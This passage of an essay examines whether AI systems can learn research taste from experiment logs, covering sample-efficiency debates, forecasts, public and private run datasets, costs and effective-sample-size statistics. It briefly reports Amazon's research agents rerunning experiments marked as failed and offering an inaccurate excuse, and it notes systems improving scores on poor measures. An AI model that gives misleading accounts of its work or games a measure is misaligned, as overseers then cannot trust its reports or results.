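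More importantly, the formula describes models trained in the usual way. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, and a different way of training might put models on another curve too. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large models on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets, changing the parameters in much bigger steps than usual. This is still a hypothesis, but the Chinchilla formula can't rule it out.

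### How much of the gap is real

Patel disputes the common reply to this comparison that evolution has already trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, arguing that the genome is too small to hold the result. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome is under one gigabyte, which strengthens the point. Evolution may instead have found good settings for the learning process, including what the brain finds rewarding. People would then still have to learn most of what they know during their lives, but with a better method than current AI training uses.

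Another reply is that people also see, hear and touch the world. Patel estimates that this raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Samuel Knoche, who has argued that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading model contains. Knoche's figure is much larger than Patel's, and they differ partly because nobody has a good way to convert sights into tokens. However, people born blind miss nearly all of this visual information and are just as intelligent, so it probably explains less than its volume suggests.

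Knoche also objects to comparing a person who has years of experience with a network that has none. Knoche argues that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is adapting nearly two decades of earlier learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, replied that no existing algorithm could do the same. If one could spend the equivalent of 18 years playing games, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would surely have built a self-driving car that way. Knoche thinks it about 60 per cent likely that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. That would be a great improvement, but the algorithm would still need hundreds of times as much practice as a teenager.

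Language models seem to learn much more efficiently from a prompt, the text a user gives them to work with. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once, without any change to its parameters. Although its main training was extremely inefficient, it can sometimes learn one more thing from very little data. Patel's point about hundreds of experts per skill shows that this doesn't work for everything, and a model loses what it learned from a prompt unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. But in the podcast that Zhang reported on, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that after hundreds of small, frequent rounds of training, a model starts to lose more general abilities it learned earlier.

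An AI system that reads detailed accounts of 50 past projects in its prompt might learn about as much from each as a person would, but a prompt can hold only a limited number of accounts. Training can use millions of outcomes, though the system will probably learn less from each one.

Systems can also reduce the real experience they need by practising in imagination. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, first learns from recordings to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft, then practises inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, without playing the real game, and did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Byrnes would still count the imagined games as practice when comparing such systems with people. Imagined training runs are also only as reliable as the system's predictions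 of how real ones turn out, and learning to make those predictions is much of what acquiring research taste requires.

AI laboratories have had little reason to economise on data because text has been cheap and plentiful. Repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much new text, but new text has usually been the better buy. Knoche expects existing ideas to close most of the remaining gap, though they would require more computing per example. If so, AI systems could learn better from scarce research outcomes once developers have a reason to pay for the extra computing.

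Finally, inefficient training can still be worth its cost. Patel imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that training, because the person could then work on only one project at a time. But a model can use the same training in billions of sessions, so its developers can afford to train it very inefficiently. This argument is strong when developers can buy more examples, but weaker for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody can buy a million well-documented answers.

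### How many outcomes an AI system needs

If a person sees 90 outcomes in a career and learns k times as much from each one as an AI system does, the system needs more than 90 × k outcomes to learn more than the person.

| How much more a person learns per outcome (k) | Outcomes an AI system must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 9,000 |
| 10,000 times | 900,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 90 million |

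A million distinct outcomes would be enough if k were below about 11,000. If each pair counts as one outcome, the 720,341 pairs of papers that Tong and colleagues collected would be enough for k up to about 8,000, and the 6,000 pairs that Wen and colleagues used for training would be enough for k up to about 67.

Patel's token ratio compares how much text people and models take in while learning language and general knowledge, starting from very little. A model that is about to learn research taste has already learned these. It has also been trained on a large share of the published research in its field, including many explanations of why methods work or fail, so it needs outcomes only to improve the judgment it already has. The ratio therefore doesn't measure k, and it isn't a reason to put the threshold between 4.5 million and 90 million outcomes.

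The two learners in Patel's comparison also learn different things. A model's trillions of training tokens cover law, medicine and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, while an 18-year-old has learned one or two languages and a great deal about everyday life. Dividing one amount of text by the other would measure relative efficiency only if both had learned the same things.

For research taste, k depends on what the outcomes contain. It could be very large if the system gets only a log of settings and scores, and much smaller if it gets the same written post-mortem as the person. It could also fall as models improve, since the same training examples may help a stronger model more.

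Researchers could measure k directly by giving people and a model the same records from a field unfamiliar to both. They would test how well each predicts new results after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and compare how many examples each needs to reach the same accuracy. k would probably depend on the kind of decision. For choosing the next training run in a familiar project, a model might already need no more examples than people do. For choosing a research direction, even a k of 100 would require more than 9,000 outcomes, each taking months or years to arrive.

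### Why Patel's forecast changed

Patel has long thought that weak learning holds AI back. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, called continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, a huge bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

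The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel was also impressed by evidence from inside the laboratories. The evaluation group METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI in its research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

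None of this shows that models have become efficient learners. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. But Patel's view of whether this prevents the automation of AI research has changed. The June essay left open whether inefficient learners could solve the remaining research problems. By November, Patel thought they could, because AI research has so many measures of progress that a computer can check, such as a model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. An AI system can test many ideas against such measures and keep the ones that work.

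The researcher Cindy Wu objected that finding the right measure is most of the work, since a system can improve its score on a poor measure without becoming more capable. Patel replied that real advances in AI tend to improve many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but also works well for generating images. Patel also described a study with a Princeton student in which better training data accounted for more of the progress in models' initial training since 2019 than better designs did. In published datasets, most of the improvement came from better filtering and better artificially generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects.

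Such trial and error suits tactical decisions, where a poor choice wastes only a few hours of computing. It works less well when each attempt is a long training run, because even a fast system can't do many of them, so good judgment about which ones to start becomes valuable again.

Other forecasters disagree despite having seen the same progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, gives about a 20 per cent chance that accelerating AI research will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

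## What experiment records exist and what they leave out

A developer who wants to train an AI system on a million research outcomes has to find records of them or pay for new experiments. Records are easy to find if a single run counts as an outcome, because one public collection holds more than ten million runs. But most of those runs are tiny, and a typical record includes a program's settings and score but not the reason anyone ran it.

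### Papers and public collections

Published papers are the most familiar records of research. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) gathered 124,816 AI papers from fourteen months of preprints for *Scientist World*. About 9,000 more appear each month, so collecting a million would take about nine years. Lu and colleagues had an AI model quickly screen their collection for good papers that propose a method and measure how much it improves a result, and 21,354 passed. The literature may still contain millions of separate results, since one paper can report dozens, but somebody would have to extract them from text and tables.

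The largest public collection of runs is on OpenML, a free platform for sharing datasets and experiments. Its home page gives a figure of more than 10 million runs. Vanschoren's slide deck *OpenML*, apparently from 2020, has the same figure, so the collection has probably grown little since. Few researchers contribute to it. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, reviewed 1,528 papers that cite the platform and found only 27 whose authors had uploaded experimental results. Members of OpenML's core team co-wrote 20 of those 27 papers.

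A few people can produce millions of runs by automating them. According to OpenML's *Runs* page, this takes only "a few for-loops", which are instructions to repeat a command. One group tried seven learning methods with many different settings on up to 119 datasets and collected over 4 million results.

OpenML's documentation gives a sample value for each field in a record. These samples don't all come from the same run, but together they show what a record contains:

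| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 | The record's number |
| Uploader | 16 | The user who submitted it |
| Task | 59 | Tell types of iris flower apart, with ten rounds of testing |
| Setup | J48, -C 0.25 -M 2 | A program that builds decision trees, and two of its settings |
| Start time | 31 July 2018, 10:57:42 | When the run began |
| Error message | "Cannot handle numeric attributes!" | Why the run failed, if it did |
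| Run details | "Custom:Hyperparameter" | Free text |
| Visibility | Public | Who can see the record |
| Score | 0.839, with a spread of 0.06 | The result on one measure, and how much it varied between rounds |

A researcher could explain a run's purpose only in the free-text field, which according to the documentation is "not really used". There is also no field for the previous run, so a reader can't tell whether the researcher was following up a surprising result or working through a list.

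NAS-Bench-101, which researchers at Google and the University of Freiburg released in 2019, is about half the size of OpenML. It covers 423,624 designs for small image-recognition networks. The researchers trained each design three times at each of four training lengths, producing about 5 million trained networks. All of them learned to classify the same set of small pictures, so the results overlap heavily.

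Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has fewer records, but they show how people's work developed. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 4,465 people's attempts at 134 competitions from 149,483 saved versions of their code. Each version has a date and a score, so you can see what someone tried after a disappointing result. The histories leave out anything people did on their own computers or didn't save.

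### Private logs

Researchers often use tracking tools such as Weights & Biases and MLflow, which save a run's settings and measurements automatically. Bischl and colleagues concede that this approach has proved much more practical than OpenML's, which requires users to register the task and the program before uploading a result. But organisations mostly use these tools internally, and none has a popular public hub for experiment logs.

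A large laboratory could easily have millions of logged runs. At the sentence-analysis project's pace of about 10,000 training jobs a year, 100 projects would log a million jobs a year. The laboratory could also link the logs to code histories, internal reports and messages, which contain some of the reasons missing from the logs. Outsiders can't train a model on any of this, and even the laboratory will have few records of runs near the largest scale.

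### Experiments that AI agents run

Developers can also have AI agents create new records. A simple way to do this is autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. As *karpathy/autoresearch* explains, the agent works through the night on a small language model, repeating the same steps:

1. It edits the program that trains the model, which is about 630 lines long.
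2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It checks whether the model's score has improved.
4. It keeps the edit if the score is better and discards it if not.

The person in charge writes a page of instructions and otherwise leaves the agent alone. Each run trains for five minutes, so the agent can't get a better score just by training for longer, and it can run about 12 experiments an hour. A chart in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. One of the successful edits halved the text the model saw at each training step, so that more steps fitted into the five minutes.

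Amazon tried the method on much more expensive experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on two parts of the company's book recommendations. One part learns which books customers buy together, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars. The other sorts books into groups, and its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes and cost a few dollars. The agents completed just over 60 of the expensive experiments and 150 of the cheap ones.

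In the expensive system, a test succeeded if the six books closest to a customer's purchase included the next book that customer bought. Engineers had spent four weeks reaching a success rate of 3.79 per cent, and the agents raised it to 6.90 per cent on the best test date and 6.18 per cent on average. A single agent had stalled at 4.17 per cent. Progress resumed after the team added a second agent to repair the code before each run and a third to suggest a new direction whenever the scores stopped improving.

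However, the agents were bad at learning from their own records. In the cheap system, the agent had instructions not to train for 100 passes over the data because that had already failed, but it did so at least six times. In the expensive system, the agents wasted about five experiments on ideas already marked as failures. These agents only read their records, and training on those records might have worked better.

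Agents produce far more records when experiments are shorter. Lu and colleagues had agents turn 1,000 papers into small research problems for other agents, using 239,506 computing jobs. They also released about 6,400 hours of records from agents trying to improve on the papers' methods. An average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments, so the records cover roughly 1,200 attempts and 30,000 experiments.

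The size of a collection of experiment records can be misleading. *Camyla* (2026), a medical image analysis project, offers 232,499 logged events for training research agents, but they come from 62 experiments, 40 successful and 22 unsuccessful.

| Records | Size | Contents | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | About 9,000 more each month | Methods and selected results | Anyone |
| OpenML | Over 10 million runs | Settings and scores | Anyone |
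| NAS-Bench-101 | About 5 million trained networks | Designs, accuracy, training time | Anyone |
| Kaggle histories from Yan and colleagues | 149,483 versions | Code, scores, dates | Anyone |
| Tracking services and laboratory logs | Probably millions of runs at a large laboratory | Settings, measurements, some notes | The owner |
| Agents' work from Lu and colleagues | 239,506 jobs and 6,400 hours of attempts | Ideas, code, logs, scores | Anyone |

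### What a million outcomes cost

If the existing records aren't good enough, a developer can pay for new ones. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a million runs of one GPU-hour each cost $2.5 million. A million projects of 40 GPU-hours each, the same budget as the multilingual text problem, cost $100 million.

| Outcome | GPU-hours | Cost of one | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average job in *Scientist World* | 0.01 | 2 cents | $24,000 |
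| Autoresearch run | 0.08 | 21 cents | $208,000 |
| One-hour run | 1 | $2.50 | $2.5 million |
| Small 40-hour project | 40 | $100 | $100 million |
| Amazon's expensive experiment, assuming 14 hours on eight GPUs | 112 | $280 | $280 million |
| Prize-winning sentence-analysis project | About 248,000 | $620,000 | $620 billion |

The table covers only GPU time. Lu and colleagues' agents also read 51 billion tokens while preparing the 1,000 problems. Even at 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $5,100, nearly as much as the GPUs. But the sentence-analysis project ran on older chips, and newer ones could do the same work in fewer hours.

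Time is less of a problem for short runs. A million five-minute experiments would take one GPU nine and a half years, but 1,000 GPUs could finish them in three and a half days.

At these prices, developers can buy practice in tactical taste cheaply, but practice in strategic taste is expensive even on favourable assumptions. If people learn 10,000 times as much from each outcome as an AI system does, the system would need 900,000 outcomes. As one-hour runs, these would cost $2.25 million, which is little for a large AI company. But if each outcome has to be a finished project like the sentence-analysis one, and people learn only 100 times as much from each, the system would need 9,000 projects, which would cost about $5.6 billion.

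### Missing reasons, ideas and failures

A system that learns taste from records has to work out what made a choice good, which is hard if the record doesn't explain the choice. Yan and colleagues tried to add the missing reasons to the Kaggle histories by having AI models label the purpose of each edit. Agreement with an independent annotator's labels was lowest for purpose. Written explanations aren't always reliable either. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) warns that laboratory notebooks and code histories often leave out the alternatives a scientist considered, or justify a decision after the fact.

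Records also can't show how an untried idea would have turned out, and this can mislead a system about the ideas that people did try. Suppose researchers expect large models to become unstable, so they train with unusually large adjustments only on small models. The log will show that large adjustments usually work, but it won't record why the researchers tried them only on small models. A system that learns this as a general rule will recommend large adjustments for large models too, and the log contains no failed run to correct it.

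Some developers are deliberately collecting rejected ideas. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a private dataset of scientists' decisions while they worked with an AI assistant, including which ideas they turned down and why. A system can learn from this dataset what scientists reject, but not whether they were right to reject it. Finding that out requires testing some of the rejected ideas, which agents can do with few resources when the experiments are small.

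Failures are missing mainly from published papers. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues that followed up on completed social-science experiments and found that researchers never submitted many of the null results (those that showed no effect). As an example of how failures can be useful, *Scaling Science* describes a model trained on old records of chemical reactions, including failed ones. The conditions it chose for making new materials worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions that people chose. This comparison doesn't show how well a model trained only on successes would have done.

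*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search, with each entry recording the hypothesis, the method and the size of any effect. People have little reason to write such entries, but agents can do it with almost no effort. *Symposium* (2026) suggests that agents publish everything they do to a shared history, including dead ends and the "lore of the laboratory" that colleagues usually pass on in conversation. Automatic logs already save failed runs along with successful ones, so fewer failures are likely to go unrecorded as agents do more of the work.

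### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge is missing from records because the people who have it can't put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser first built in Canada. Articles described the design, but no laboratory in the study got a laser working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, not just someone who knew about it, and some laboratories failed even with that help.

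One obstacle was that the wire between two of the laser's electrical parts had to be short, which builders didn't know at first. Some had copied a layout that happened to have short wires. Their lasers worked without their knowing that the length mattered, so they had no reason to write it down or mention it to anyone else.

Unwritten knowledge is less of a problem in machine learning, because a copy of a program includes every detail, whether or not anyone knows it matters. In other sciences, even work done on a computer can depend on unwritten steps. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), which draws on Collins's later work, tests whether AI agents can recover such steps when they reproduce astronomy papers from start to finish. But a copy of a program doesn't contain its author's judgment. For example, an experienced researcher may glance at a chart and suspect a bug without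 being able to say why.

A system trained only on a laboratory's logs would lack the experience of the people who work there. They know which results surprised everyone, which ideas the group dismissed over lunch and whose code tends to have mistakes. Interviews could recover some of this knowledge, but not the part that people don't realize they have.

One reply is that agents leave much fuller records than people do. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) contains 558 transcripts of agents working on scientific tasks. Each step has nine fields, including the agent's thoughts, errors, confidence and reasons for changing course. Three leading models succeeded in 84 to 89 per cent of cases, but one made about thirty times as many errors along the way as another, which a log of final results would not have shown.

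Unlike a scientist's notebook, a transcript can contain everything an agent read and wrote. But the reasons an agent gives may be wrong. When Amazon's agents repeated a failed experiment, they said the context was different this time. A system trained to imitate such transcripts would learn both the mistake and the excuse, so developers would also need to train it on how the experiments turned out.

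Agents may also try too few kinds of ideas. Yan and colleagues compared people with two agent systems, Codex and MLEvolve, on seven Kaggle competitions. People made a major change of approach in 25 per cent of their edits. Codex did so in 9 per cent, and spent much of its time adjusting how it combined models it already had. MLEvolve changed approach in 58 per cent of its edits but gained nothing from it on average. The best human competitors often returned to an approach they had set aside, while the agents did so only once in all their runs. Both systems used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger models may explore more widely. But if agents have narrow habits, even a million of their transcripts would contain little evidence about the choices they never make.

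### Descriptions and practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies lack the data to practise most kinds of work. Reed says most writing about a task describes it or gives advice, but doesn't record anyone doing it. Training a model on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's own example is the board game Dominion, which Anthropic's Claude isn't very good at even though there is plenty of strategy advice online.

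If no record of a task exists, learning more from each example doesn't help. Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either, because a system confined to a data centre can't check whether it is improving at work in the outside world. Success often depends on what customers or opponents will do, which nobody knows in advance. Reed therefore expects AI systems to learn most skills by working in the real economy, and doubts that automating AI research would quickly make them superhuman at everything else.

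Reed admits that this is partly a guess, and it may underestimate how much skills carry over from one task to another. Programming and many machine-learning experiments are also a large exception. Code is a complete record of the work it does, so models can practise programming directly. They can practise many machine-learning experiments directly too, because an agent can run and score them entirely on a computer. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) observes that much AI research consists of running variations on existing experiments, and that AI can learn to choose the variations. For such work, logs and automated loops let models learn from the experiments themselves as well as from what people write about them.

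Most of what exists on choosing research problems is commentary. Papers and grant proposals explain why a problem seemed worth studying, usually after the scientist had settled on it, and they rarely list the alternatives. AI companies could give agents real practice by letting them pick their own problems and recording the results, but they would have to pay for a whole project to get each outcome.

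## How many independent lessons a large log contains

A million logged runs contain far fewer than a million independent lessons, because runs from the same project usually share their code, data, scoring method and basic idea. If a quirk in one project's data favours small models, it favours them in all 500 of that project's runs, and the 500th run adds very little to what the first few showed. A better measure of a log than its number of runs is its effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information.

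### Counting runs that resemble each other

Survey statisticians have long dealt with this problem. It is cheaper to interview fifty people in one town than fifty people scattered across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. The usual correction is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For an experiment log, n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per project, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two runs from the same project. If ρ is 0, runs from the same project are no more alike than runs from different projects, and if ρ is 1, all runs from the same project give the same result.

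*The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy*, a study of medical teaching, planned for 396 students in 33 tutorial groups of 12 and assumed a ρ of 0.05. The divisor is then 1 + 11 × 0.05, or 1.55, so the 396 students count as about 255 independent ones.

The correction is much larger for a log with many runs per project. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a log has 1,000,000 runs from 2,000 projects, with 500 runs in each, and that ρ is 0.5:

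n_eff = 1,000,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.5) = 1,000,000 / 250.5 ≈ 3,990

By the break-even rule, an AI learns more from 3,990 effective outcomes than a person does from 90 only if the person learns less than about 44 times as much per outcome as the AI. If every run were a separate lesson, the limit would be 11,000 times.

### Why longer projects barely help

To see where the formula comes from, treat each run's score as the sum of two parts, one that all runs of the project share and one specific to the run. ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the project. If σ² is the variance of a single score and g is the number of projects, the variance of the log's average score is:

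σ² × (ρ/g + (1 − ρ)/(g × m))

Adding runs to each project shrinks only the second term, so the effective sample size can never exceed g/ρ, which is 2,000/0.5 = 4,000 in the example. Adding projects shrinks both terms, so the effective sample size can grow without limit.

| Projects | Runs per project | Total runs | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 1 million | 3,992 |
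| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 million | 3,996 |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 100 million | just under 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 1 million | 7,968 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 million | 181,818 |

Doubling the length of every project adds a million runs but provides only as much information as four more independent runs. Spreading the original million runs over twice as many projects nearly doubles the effective sample size, but it requires ideas for 2,000 more projects.

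Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* considers a trial with five such clusters on each side. If ρ is above 0.079, the trial can't have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, however many patients each cluster contains. The planners of a national health survey, described in *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)*, likewise concluded that adding places was more efficient than examining more people in each.

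*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found a similar pattern in machine learning, using over 40,000 human demonstrations collected in different surroundings and with different objects. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises the results. Gains levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs, but adding more pairs kept improving performance. On a water-pouring task with one object per environment, the robot's score rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with 16.

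### How alike the runs of a project are

The result depends heavily on ρ, which nobody seems to have measured for research logs. Most values in education lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, and the planners of the German health survey expected values between 0.005 and 0.036. An ρ of 0.5 is high by those standards. If ρ were 0.2, the million runs in the example would count as 9,920 independent runs, and the person would have to learn 110 times as much per outcome to keep up. If ρ were 0.05, they would count as about 38,500, and the person would have to learn 428 times as much.

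But two runs of one project may differ in a single line of code, so they can have much more in common than students in a tutorial group, who share little more than a teacher and a timetable. The ρ for runs could well be above 0.5. If it were 0.9, the million runs would count as only 2,220 independent runs.

Projects can also be much longer than 500 runs. If they were all as long as the sentence-analysis project, the log would cover only 209 of them. With a ρ of 0.5, the log would count as about 418 independent runs, and a person who learned five times as much from each outcome would learn more in total than the AI.

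### The same log for two different questions

A log's effective sample size depends on the question being asked, because the question determines what counts as a lesson. For example, if every project in the log tried both a high and a low learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step, a system can compare the two rates within each project. This comparison cancels out whatever the runs share, such as an odd dataset or an unusual scoring method.

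The correlation helps with this comparison. In the simple model above, with half of each project's runs at each rate, the million runs are as informative as n/(1 − ρ) unrelated runs, or two million if ρ is 0.5. This assumes that changing the rate has the same effect in every project. In practice, a rate that suits one model may ruin another, so a system recommending a rate for a new project still needs experience of many projects.

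The log is far less useful for deciding which project to start. Only comparisons between projects show whether one was worth starting, so the 2,000 projects provide at most 2,000 outcomes, however many learning rates were compared within each. (The figure of 3,990 is higher because it is measured in single runs, and the average of 500 runs is more reliable than one run.) The person's 90 outcomes are also finished projects, so the fairest comparison for strategic taste is 2,000 to 90. The system has the advantage only if people learn less than about 22 times as much from each project as it does.

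### How many tasks a system needs

In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) measured how learning improves with the number of different tasks. They trained mostly small neural networks on 1,162 tasks, such as classifying images or predicting text. On each task they tried 5,000 combinations of training settings and ran each one five times, for a total of 29 million runs. They used the results to build an ordered list of settings to try on any new task.

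The list got better at unfamiliar tasks as the researchers built it from more tasks, and it took more than 100 tasks to come close to its best performance. This surprised them, because a fixed list is about the simplest strategy a system could learn. In a separate test, they built lists without any tasks from one broad type, such as networks that process sequences, and tried them on that type. The lists still needed only about a tenth as many trials as random search. So lessons carry over to new kinds of problem, at least for training settings.

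A system can sometimes beat experts with far fewer tasks. *TabRepo* (Salinas and Erickson, 2023) collected 786,000 results by testing 1,310 model configurations on 200 datasets, with three ways of splitting each dataset. A program then picked a short list of configurations that complemented each other. With only about 10 datasets to learn from, the program picked models whose combined predictions began to outperform AutoGluon, a leading automatic system whose default configurations experts had chosen by hand. Gains levelled off at around 150 datasets. AutoGluon later adopted a learned list as its default.

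Ten datasets are enough to improve on experts' choices for a narrow, repetitive decision, so the system doesn't need millions of independent lessons. But once the gains level off, it will learn little about that decision from millions more runs of the same kind, and may learn nothing about others. *Pre-Hoc Predictions in AutoML* (2025) uses a set of results from the same project that covers 175 datasets, with 4,590 results for each, or about 803,000 in total. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, they would count as about 350 independent ones.

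*Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) describes an even more lopsided log, with about 50,000 runs on only 24 tasks. The tasks also overlap, since they use only nine datasets and two of those account for half the tasks. Still, on most test tasks, a system trained on other tasks in the log found good settings at least three times as fast as the best method of a different kind and at least seven times as fast as random search. The researchers warn, however, that a system trained on few tasks can start with assumptions so wrong that its predictions for a new task are far off.

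In several of these tests, the most successful version learned from only about a quarter of the log. The runs in that quarter used the same randomly chosen settings on every task, which made the tasks easy to compare, while the other runs used different settings each time. A developer planning a log for training can therefore get more from a smaller number of comparable runs.

### Redundancy in scientific databases

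Databases of materials give a more direct measure of how much a large collection repeats itself. Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023), in *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, trained models on three databases of computed properties, such as the energy released or absorbed when a crystal forms. They tested how many entries that seemed to add little they could remove before the typical prediction error rose by 10 per cent. In the most extreme case, they could remove 95 per cent of the entries.

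The removed entries were mostly about common types of material. Models trained on a selected 10 per cent of that database predicted the other 90 per cent more accurately than they predicted a random test set, so the remaining entries contained little new information. A more recent study, *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (2025), also found that training on a tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it.

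The extra entries didn't prepare the models for unfamiliar materials either. When Li and colleagues tested models on materials added in later versions of the databases, errors were often more than three times, and in one case more than seven times, as high as on familiar ones. Training on a small, varied part of a newer version gave much better predictions for its materials than training on ten times as many entries from the older version. Research has the same difficulty, since the choices that need the most taste are often about things nobody has tried.

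However, how many entries are redundant depends on the model learning from them. To predict formation energy to within the 10 per cent limit, a simple method needed 13 to 17 per cent of the entries, while the most accurate neural network needed 30 to 55 per cent. The better model was still learning from entries that added little for the simpler one. If the same is true of experiment logs, a more capable AI system will get more lessons from the same log, and an estimate based on today's models may be too low. These percentages are for predicting properties of crystals, though, and a log of research decisions could be more or less repetitive.

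### Projects from the same laboratory

The calculation so far has treated the 2,000 projects as independent, but they rarely are, because researchers in one laboratory share tools, habits and opinions about what works. *Researcher bias* (2014) found an example of this in studies of software that predicts which parts of a program contain faults. It covered 42 studies, according to *The Untold Impact of Learning Approaches on Software Fault-Proneness Predictions* (2022). The research group accounted for more of the variation in reported performance than the dataset or the measurements did, and the choice of learning algorithm accounted for the least.

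*Comments on "Researcher bias"* objected that groups tend to reuse the same datasets and kinds of measurement, which makes it hard to separate a group's influence from that of its data and measurements. After allowing for this, the critics found that the group mattered less than the kind of measurement. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes, in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, answered that the critics had used only 21 per cent of the original data. Under either explanation, results from one group resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. An AI system that learns from such papers and ignores this may credit the algorithm with effects of the group's habits.

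The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 2,000 projects come from 20 laboratories with 100 projects each, and that the correlation between projects in one laboratory is 0.1. The 2,000 projects then count as only 183, about twice a person's 90.

But the person's record should be corrected too. If their 90 projects all come from one laboratory, the same correlation reduces them to 9 independent lessons, and the system is ahead by a factor of 20, close to the 22 from before. Knowing one laboratory's peculiarities is also more useful to a scientist, who mostly needs to choose projects that suit that laboratory, than to a system that has to advise many.

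### Noise, copies and runs that follow from earlier runs

Two runs with identical settings usually give slightly different scores, because training involves random choices such as the model's starting values. Suppose one idea is truly better than another by half a point, and repeated runs of either vary with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher tries each idea once, the better one scores higher only 64 per cent of the time. A label that is right 64 per cent of the time carries about an eighteenth as much information as one that is always right. With 16 runs of each idea, the better one would have the higher average 92 per cent of the time, but the log would then contain 32 runs for one comparison.

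This problem is worst for expensive experiments, because researchers can't afford to repeat them. Salinas and Erickson mention that researchers looking for better network designs have used too few repeats to tell their methods apart from random search. Noise can also make the effective sample size misleadingly large. It lowers ρ, so the log counts as more unrelated runs, but each of those runs is just as noisy, so there is correspondingly less to learn from it.

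Duplicate runs within a long project have little effect on the effective sample size. If a fifth of the runs in the original example are duplicates, removing them leaves 800,000 runs, and the effective sample size stays at about 3,990 because each project still has many runs. Copies of whole projects reduce it more. If 500 of the 2,000 projects are students repeating the same online tutorial, counting them as a single project lowers it to about 3,000. Duplicates can also make a trained system look better than it is if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data.

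In most real logs, researchers or agents also choose each run in light of earlier ones. This makes sense when the goal is a good result, but it can distort the log. If an agent tries two equally good methods once each and one has an unlucky run, the agent may drop that method and run the other 99 more times. The log will then make the dropped method look worse than it is.

*Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* reports a related problem with a program that repeatedly updated its model on runs the model had suggested. The researchers note that such a program easily overfits, which means its model fits chance features of the few results as if they were general patterns. A similar program did better when experts had carefully set its starting assumptions. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing some runs at random, which wastes computing on poor options but shows how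 they perform.

### Taste that goes out of date

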